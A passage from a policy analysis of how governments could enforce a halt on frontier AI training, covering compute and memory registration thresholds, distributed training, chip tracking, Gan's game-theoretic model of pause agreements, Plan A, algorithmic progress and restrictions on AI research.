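The draft also measured clusters only by processing power, although memory limits how large a model each site can train. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the registration threshold and still hold a large model. MIRI therefore added a second threshold of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A site now has to register if it exceeds either threshold.

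*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the full study behind the change, estimates how the change affects a violator. The largest model that fits on an unregistered site falls from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator needs about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run costs roughly 50% more. MIRI had said in its April summary that the cost would nearly double.

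An extra 50% would raise the hardware cost of such a run from about $31 million to $46 million, which wouldn't stop a government or a large company. The greater number of sites matters more, because each needs equipment and staff. But the change doesn't raise the estimated cost of breaking MIRI's own cap, because in Rahman's results the cheapest hardware for a 10^24 FLOP run costs under $2 million and is already within the new memory limit.

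These results come from a simulator, and nobody has tried distributed training at the largest scales it covers. Rahman set its main efficiency factors using experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large. The simulator also assumes that a violator has all the training data it needs and can train for up to two years. The result for 10^24 FLOP is fairly reliable, since the actual training run for Covenant-72B used about half that much compute. The estimates above 10^26 FLOP are much less certain.

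### Other ways to find a distributed run

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | high | low | extreme | no |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
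| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | high | low | very low | yes |
| Memory threshold | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low | yes |

None of the measures rates "high" against a state. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and no one has tested the measures against a real hidden run.

In a location check, a trusted server would send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. If many chips stopped replying, the authorities would know that something was wrong. But today's chips lack the necessary mechanism, and many can't have it added later, so the checks would miss those chips for as long as they remain useful.

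Whistleblowers could help immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and Rahman suggests something similar for secret training. The more sites a violator runs, the more people know about them. But in the full study, even a 10^26 FLOP run needs fewer than 5,000 sites, and a run just over MIRI's cap needs so few that a small, loyal team could look after them. This conflicts with MIRI's argument that somebody would be bound to talk because a distributed run would need tens of thousands of sites.

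Financial investigators would also find smaller runs harder to detect. Rahman estimates that a distributed run the size of the one that trained Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would need about $441 million of hardware. A private company could hardly buy that much unnoticed, but an order for $2 million of chips is unremarkable. Inspections are useful for runs of any size, because evidence from one site can lead to the others, but inspectors first need a reason to visit one.

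Governments can also stop registered sites from joining training runs spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart propose letting the chips inside a data center communicate quickly with each other while restricting the connection to the outside. That connection could carry enough data to answer users' questions, but not enough to train a model efficiently with other sites.

If training is distributed across sites, the total number of untraced chips matters more than the size of each building. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommended in 2024 that governments focus on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. If a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would use at least an eighth of them. A 10^24 FLOP run of the same length would use about one in 8,000, and no chip count is likely to be that accurate.

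## Whether the spread of weaker models undermines a halt at the frontier

One objection to much of the worry about falling costs is that a training run too small for inspectors to find may do little harm if it only produces a model like those people already have. A halt at the frontier is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it forbids developers to build anything better than the best existing models. A hundred companies could match last year's best model without breaking that rule or creating superintelligence. Their models may help criminals, but governments can treat that as a separate problem and use the defences that Toner and others propose.

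The objection is correct about what a halt at the frontier forbids. (MIRI's draft is stricter because it sets its cap below the frontier.) But a developer that has matched the frontier could move past it much sooner than one two years behind.

### Reaching the frontier and exceeding it

Suppose five developers can match the best existing model when a halt begins, and fifty can three years later. Any of the fifty could then secretly train a model that exceeds the halt's limit, so the halt can fail even if the other forty-nine obey it.

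Weaker models can also help with the research needed to build models beyond the halt's limit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do. They couldn't do this for models downloaded to private machines.

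If danielms is right that small labs lack the compute to do much AI research with such models, this part of the reply applies mainly to companies and states with large clusters.

Fewer developers are likely to exceed the frontier than to reach it, because a developer at the frontier has no one ahead of it to copy.

### How a follower catches a halted leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country that halts and a follower that carries on. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a lot while the follower is far behind and hardly at all once the follower has nearly caught up.

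If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months is:

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is a follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both at the moment the leader halts.

Suppose the initial gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower gains 16.7 points a month at first, which would close the gap in six months if it continued, but diffusion adds fewer points as the gap shrinks. With u = 13.3 ÷ 3.4, or about 3.9, the formula gives a closing time of ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months. The first ten points take 19 days, and the last ten take two and a half months.

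The same arithmetic gives a different result past the frontier, where only the follower's own research counts. The last column of the table extends Gan's example.

| Follower's own research | Time to reach the frozen frontier | Time to go 100 points beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 points a month | 8 months | 15 months |
| 3.4 points a month | 12 months | 2½ years |
| 0.34 points a month | 28 months | about 25 years |

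A follower with a tenth of the leader's research capacity takes a little over twice as long to reach the frontier, but ten times as long to go the same distance beyond it. This partly supports the objection, since many developers could match a frozen frontier but few could soon exceed it.

The table's last column understates how fast the follower progresses, because in Gan's full model the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. The table may also overstate how easy it is to catch up. Diffusion takes no compute in the model, so even a country with hardly any chips would close most of the gap. In practice, a follower needs chips to turn borrowed knowledge into a trained model.

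### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Suppose both countries agree to pause, but the follower secretly carries on. If the leader finds out before the follower catches up, it can restart and stay ahead. At the start of the pause, it has 12 months to find out.

However, both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it closes the same gap faster. It would need 8.61 months after a one-year pause, but only 5.74 months after a two-year pause. Comparing the two countries' models would not reveal this change, because neither country's models would have improved.

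To see when the clock runs out, Gan asks whether both governments would still choose the agreement. The model gives each outcome a value to each country:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a country that advances secretly and gets away with it
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances

Each country gets 2.5 from pausing together and 1.0 from racing, so neither will spend more than the difference of 1.5 on monitoring. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its secret advance isn't discovered in time. If inspectors do discover it in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0 from racing. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the cheater's payoff then averages about 2.5, the same as complying. As the time for discovery shortens, inspectors have to search harder to keep the chance at 32%, and monitoring costs more.

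| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | no |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months and the cost reaches 1.5. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would rather race than pay for inspections.

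If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that began cheating any later would not catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. With a two-month delay between discovering a violation and restarting, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. The two countries could also commit to equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify it. That would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and in Gan's illustration the agreement then holds until month 25.5.

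Deterrence in this model only means that a follower wouldn't gain from cheating on average. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, this would cost each of them 5.2, more than three times what either would pay.

### What lies behind the dates

The main inputs, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, are judgements by the AI Futures Project rather than measurements. It estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress depends on American models and algorithms. The estimated lead fits AISI's measurements of open-weight models, but the catch-up time is hard to test unless a leader halts.

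Gan works backwards from these figures. For a follower six months behind to need 12 months, diffusion has to supply 81% of its progress at the start. The simpler formula above gives 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. The 81% follows from two guesses, so it isn't evidence of how much Chinese companies copy.

The baseline also implies that the follower does very little research of its own, about as much as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. Yet China had roughly a fifth as much compute as the United States in May 2025. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute should do research at about 45% of the leader's speed, compared with 13% in the baseline. The closest case Gan calculates is 42%, where the follower catches up in 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. National totals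 are a crude guide to how much compute goes to research, but the baseline may greatly overstate how long an agreement would last.

The assumption that compute doubles every six months is probably too pessimistic. It implies fourfold growth each year, while Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year. With slower growth, the catch-up time would fall more slowly.

Gan invented the values for each outcome, as the paper says, and also the cost of monitoring. That cost covers only the resources spent. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of verification, and governments might care more about leaks than about the money.

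The dates change drastically with the assumed risks of catastrophe, so 18.9 months is not a reliable estimate of how long a treaty would last. Gan replaces the invented risks with those from the model's own scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would then rather wait than restart, so it couldn't credibly threaten to restart until safety research had made racing less deadly. The agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little by pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

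Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it at the frozen frontier. In the same model, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This is because the follower slows down once it has nobody to copy. The time until the follower overtakes therefore matters to the leader only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military reasons. But supporters of a halt want nobody to pass the frozen frontier, so for them a follower that does so has defeated the halt even if the leader would later overtake it.

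### Plan A's five-year pause

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, says the two governments would control the sale of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides could audit. Before the pause, they would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. During the pause, they would use the expert-level AIs to work out how to make more advanced systems safe.

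Five years is far longer than any of Gan's dates, and Gan presents the clock as a test that Plan A has to pass. But the dates don't apply directly to Plan A. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's begins at a much higher level of AI capability, where Gan assumes that the same chips produce research ten times as fast.

A shared ceiling would also leave the two countries roughly equal. Any secret advance would then put the cheater ahead at once, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't begin if six months is enough. Both differences make a five-year pause look harder to keep.

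Plan A's chip controls are a strong counterargument. Gan's cheater can use all the new compute its country installs during the pause. Under Plan A, those chips would go straight to audited data centers, and a secret project would have only the chips it had hidden beforehand. In Gan's proof, the catch-up time falls because the follower's research capacity grows. If that capacity stayed fixed, the catch-up time would stop falling. It would fall again if better algorithms made the hidden chips more productive, so Plan A still depends on slowing algorithmic progress.

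According to Astral Codex Ten, inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5% is about 300,000. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, those could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 40 days. A hidden project could therefore break every proposed training limit long before it threatened the balance of power. The 1.5% estimate also assumes that inspectors are good at tracing chips, since Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound for untraced chips is about 5%.

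Audited but unused chips could still be dangerous if a government openly abandoned the deal. The AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder" because they could fuel very rapid AI progress once the agreement collapsed. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips.

Plan A would also publish all AI research. That would make inspection easier and reduce companies' incentive to make discoveries, but anyone running a secret project could read the results too. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Publishing everything would presumably shorten that time.

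### Adding third countries

Gan's game has only two players, so anything about third countries goes beyond the paper.

A country that never signs can advance openly, so the signatories would know about it without inspections. They would have to decide how to respond before it passes them. Based on the figures in the first table, even an outsider with a tenth of the follower's research capacity would reach the frozen frontier in 28 months. The signatories could cut off its supply of chips or restart their own development. They might not need to restart at full speed, because a leader in Gan's model can keep a follower from overtaking by putting just under 1% of its compute into capability research. But doing so little research would leave them hardly any time to respond to surprises, and even that much would end the halt.

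If nothing else changes, a country that does sign can make the agreement harder to sustain but not easier. Every member has to find cheating unprofitable and monitoring worth its cost. In Gan's condition, the country most tempted to cheat determines how much monitoring the agreement needs, and the country that gains least from the agreement determines how much everyone will pay for that monitoring.

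With more countries, each would expect a smaller share of control after a race. Suppose three equal countries each expect a third of control instead of half, and all of Gan's other numbers stay the same. Pausing together is then worth 1.9 to each country and racing 0.6, but a successful secret advance is still worth 3.2. Deterring cheating requires a 50% chance of discovering it, and inspectors need a window of at least 14.4 months to provide that chance at a burden the countries will accept. The follower catches up in 12 months, so the agreement can't begin. A country that discovered cheating would also gain nothing by restarting, since waiting is worth 0.6 too. A three-way race would probably be more dangerous than a two-way one, which would make cooperation more valuable but the threat to restart even less believable.

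Plan A would win over other countries by offering them data centers, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, in return for following rules on which they would have almost no vote. Astral Codex Ten considers this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Plan A itself seems less sure that other countries matter so little. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a deal between "all major world powers", and a summary by Rodriguez and Cox says the agreement should eventually cover every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. In Gan's terms, the benefits could work if countries that cheated lost them, because they would raise the value of cooperation. They would have to be large to win over a country that could otherwise hope to lead.

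The choice of rule also affects how many countries will match the leader. In Gan's pause, every country stops where it is, so the follower stays six months behind and the leader keeps some time to respond. A common ceiling at the frontier would let the follower catch up without cheating, and the leader would lose that time. Governments that want a long halt therefore have reason to restrict developers below the frontier as well, though followers would have to accept staying behind until it ended.

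## When a halt would stop being enforceable

Governments can enforce a limit on training only while breaking it takes more chips than somebody can hide. The number of chips needed falls every year as methods improve, while the smallest site that inspectors can find stays roughly the same size. These two trends can be used to calculate when enforcement would end, but small changes in the assumptions move that date by years.

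### How soon a large run would fit a hidden site

An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a training run gets 40% of that, one chip performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, and 1,000 chips perform about 1.25 × 10^25.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, as much as Grok 4, the largest known training run. That is 40 times what 1,000 chips can do in a year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it takes about 3.4 years to fall fortyfold. The general formula is:

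Years = ln(compute needed today ÷ compute the site performs in a year) ÷ ln(annual fall)

The table applies it to the main estimates of the annual fall and to the sizes of site that matter to inspectors.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | What inspectors face | 3× a year | 6× | 10× | 20× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | mostly detectable unless someone hides it | 1.3 years | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
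| 1,000 | cooling like a hospital's | 3.4 years | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | fits in a shipping container | 5.5 years | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 16 | needs no registration under MIRI's draft | 7.1 years | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Counting from the end of 2026, the dates when a year-long training run could start range from spring 2027 to early 2034. At the tenfold rate, Ho's best guess, a site of 1,000 chips reaches that point in August 2028. The finished model would come a year later.

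Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at nearly their full rated speed, which makes every date ten months earlier at the threefold rate and five months earlier at the tenfold rate. The last row also assumes that small sites work alone, which makes a halt look easier to enforce than it would be. Sixty-three sites of 16 chips, linked over the internet, have as much computing power as one site of 1,000, though they would lose some of it waiting for each other.

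Deliberate concealment is worse, because Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under five months today. If a state already has one, a halt is already unenforceable for any capability that takes this much compute.

### Better detection or slower progress

If inspectors learned to find sites of 1,000 chips as reliably as they now find sites of 10,000, they would gain 2.1 years at the threefold rate, one year at the tenfold rate and less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Each further tenfold improvement in detection would add the same amount of time, but would presumably be harder to achieve.

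Slowing the research helps more, because it lengthens the whole period. If a tenfold fall took two years instead of one, every figure in the 10× column would double.

A year or two wouldn't be enough for MIRI's purposes. One possible condition that Scher and colleagues list for lifting the restrictions is that the field of alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, has been solving problems for years. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Koopmanschap and Barten leave for future work the question of how much a ban would slow the fall in costs.

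### How much compute past innovations took

A cap on compute might slow research without banning it, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure this effect. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models trained for the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware used.

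Most of the research behind the 36 innovations took little computation by today's standards. All the experiments in "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

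Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if no researcher could have used more compute than GPT-2's training took. A cap of eight H100s, which is half of what MIRI's draft would let people own without registering, would have allowed about the same share. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the computation used to develop each new innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out innovations that took almost none. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap would then hinder research more, and inspectors would learn of many of the experiments, those above MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

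Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models, so the innovations took more compute than the figures show. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute and look for ideas that need less of it to test. They could also get around a cap on hardware by running their chips for longer. The count also gives all 36 innovations equal weight, though a few of them may account for most of the progress.

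### Whether the biggest advances need big clusters

The latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better division of compute between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes grow with the size of the training run. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips.

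Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on a small model. When he and his colleagues combined three innovations that help at every scale, training became 3.5 times as efficient. They estimate a gain of 10- to 50-fold or more from the largest advances, which need a lot of compute to show their value. One of their examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Its developers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was rarely a problem, and its usefulness only became clear as models grew.

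If discovering the next big advance requires large clusters, a halt would slow the progress that would make it unenforceable. But the transformer fits this argument poorly. Its benefits grow with scale, yet its inventors found it with very little compute and could see at once that it was better. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the transformers in the original paper matched rival translation systems that had used 20 to 50 times as much compute. A cap at MIRI's level would not have prevented that discovery.

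An inspector would also count much larger runs as small than these studies do. The 3,360-fold total gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about what one H100 does in a year. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could do a run a thousand times as large in the same time, so it would get most of the benefit of methods that work best at scale.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also points out that algorithms have kept improving at the same pace even though few companies can do very large runs. Josephson replies that a leading company's "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers have. That is a good reply about independent researchers, but a government could hide a few hundred chips fairly easily.

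A better reason to expect a slowdown is that part of the measured progress came from training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer. Anyone who breaks a halt will already be using a transformer, so they can't get that gain again.

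Innovations that help equally at every scale accounted for progress of 9% a year. If progress slowed to that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would need 43 years to reach the capability in the first table, instead of one to three. But this estimate leaves out better data, which Ho thinks explains most of the recent gains. It also assumes that nobody finds another advance as large as the transformer. A single discovery that made training 40 times more efficient at the scale of the hidden run would put that capability within the site's reach immediately.

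Researchers also disagree about how much the transformer contributed to algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it can explain to the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the threefold rate, puts the transformer's share at about 20% and finds no clear slowdown in progress after its introduction. If the lower share is right, much more of the progress came from other improvements, which a cap on compute might not stop. A treaty shouldn't depend on the higher share, because that figure is extrapolated from small experiments.

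### Banning the research itself

MIRI's draft also restricts research, because a cap might not be enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) looks at how governments could check that everyone obeys such restrictions.

The number of people involved ranges from thousands, counting only the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of those who matter to frontier research. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level if governments made the work a crime, but he calls this speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

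The dates depend heavily on the guess. If the speed of progress were proportional to research effort, cutting effort to 10% would extend the 1.6 years for a site of 1,000 chips at the tenfold rate to 16 years. But researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them would probably reduce progress by less than nine-tenths. If speed were proportional to the square root of effort, the same cut would extend the 1.6 years to only about five, and reaching 16 years would require a cut to 1%.

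Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. They differ according to whom the inspectors are watching:

- **Secret projects.** Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search buildings at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such searches at any site in a member state, though no member has ever asked for one.
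- **Known AI companies.** Software could check all their code for forbidden research and show inspectors only the suspicious parts. Inspectors could also work inside the companies full-time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978.
- **Registered chips.** Inspectors would already be checking large training runs for methods newer than the halt. A secret team might still invent a better algorithm, but it couldn't use a large legal cluster to exploit it.

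Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start quickly, while most methods of checking what chips are doing need more development. These measures would give governments a lot of power over scientists, and Scher warns that governments could misuse it to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

The main gap in enforcement is a secret data center. A state that runs one can protect its researchers from prosecution, and it needs far fewer of them than the world employs today. Cutting total research effort to 5% of today's level would offer little protection if the remaining 5% were a few hundred excellent researchers working for one government with thousands of hidden chips.

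### When AI systems do the research

Monitoring people can enforce a halt only while people do the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. The paper also cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out projects lasting months by mid-2028. At the tenfold rate, a site of 1,000 chips would reach the capability in the first table at around the same time.

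Once AI systems match expert researchers, a secret project would no longer have to recruit scientists who might talk. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Leading developers have something like one or two million H100-equivalents, so that is roughly one researcher per chip. A hidden site of 1,000 chips could do the work of about a thousand researchers, though it would have no chips left for experiments.

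How much that matters depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several points at which progress could stall, including compute for experiments and compute for training the next model. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers can substitute for compute, but when they account for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers are of little use without more chips.

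In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suggest that AI researchers could partly get round the shortage, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. They warn that measures based on computing power would quickly go out of date if software improved rapidly. Chan and colleagues cite estimates which imply that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if there were no other bottlenecks. At that speed, a remaining 1.6 years of research would take about two months.

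Those estimates are for the industry as it is, with leading companies free to use all their chips. A hidden project would have a tiny fraction of that compute, so it would probably speed up much less. But it would only need methods that work on its own cluster, so it wouldn't have to test them at the scale of the largest companies.

Scher suggests stopping developers from training AI systems that can do this research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of research skill. Inspectors could also restrict registered chips to approved models. Neither measure would stop someone from running a capable model already copied to a hidden site. Research restrictions therefore gain the most time if they start before such models exist, or at least before anyone publishes their weights.

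### The number nobody knows

All these dates start from a capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is only an example. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. The next table shows how long a site with 1,000 chips would need for other starting points.

| Compute a dangerous model would take today | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
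|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | already possible | already possible | already possible |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 years | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.4 years | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 6.1 years | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 10.3 years | 4.9 | 2.8 |

Researchers can't fill in the first column from past training runs. Scaling laws estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but not at what point it becomes able to do something dangerous. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both have changed.

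MIRI accepts that its limits are a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the halt begins, and that 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody checks, will remain too little even if someone secretly improves those methods.

The rates in the table also mostly describe followers catching up with an existing model. A secret project that wanted to go beyond the frozen frontier would have no model to copy, so it would probably take longer than those rates imply, unless AI systems were doing the research.

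If a leading company trains a dangerous model before a halt begins, the cost of training no longer matters much, because anyone who gets hold of the weights needs only enough chips to run them.

MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible once a halt had stopped progress in algorithms and data, because scaling laws would then apply. Governments would have to set the first limit without knowing the right number, but they might be able to correct it later.
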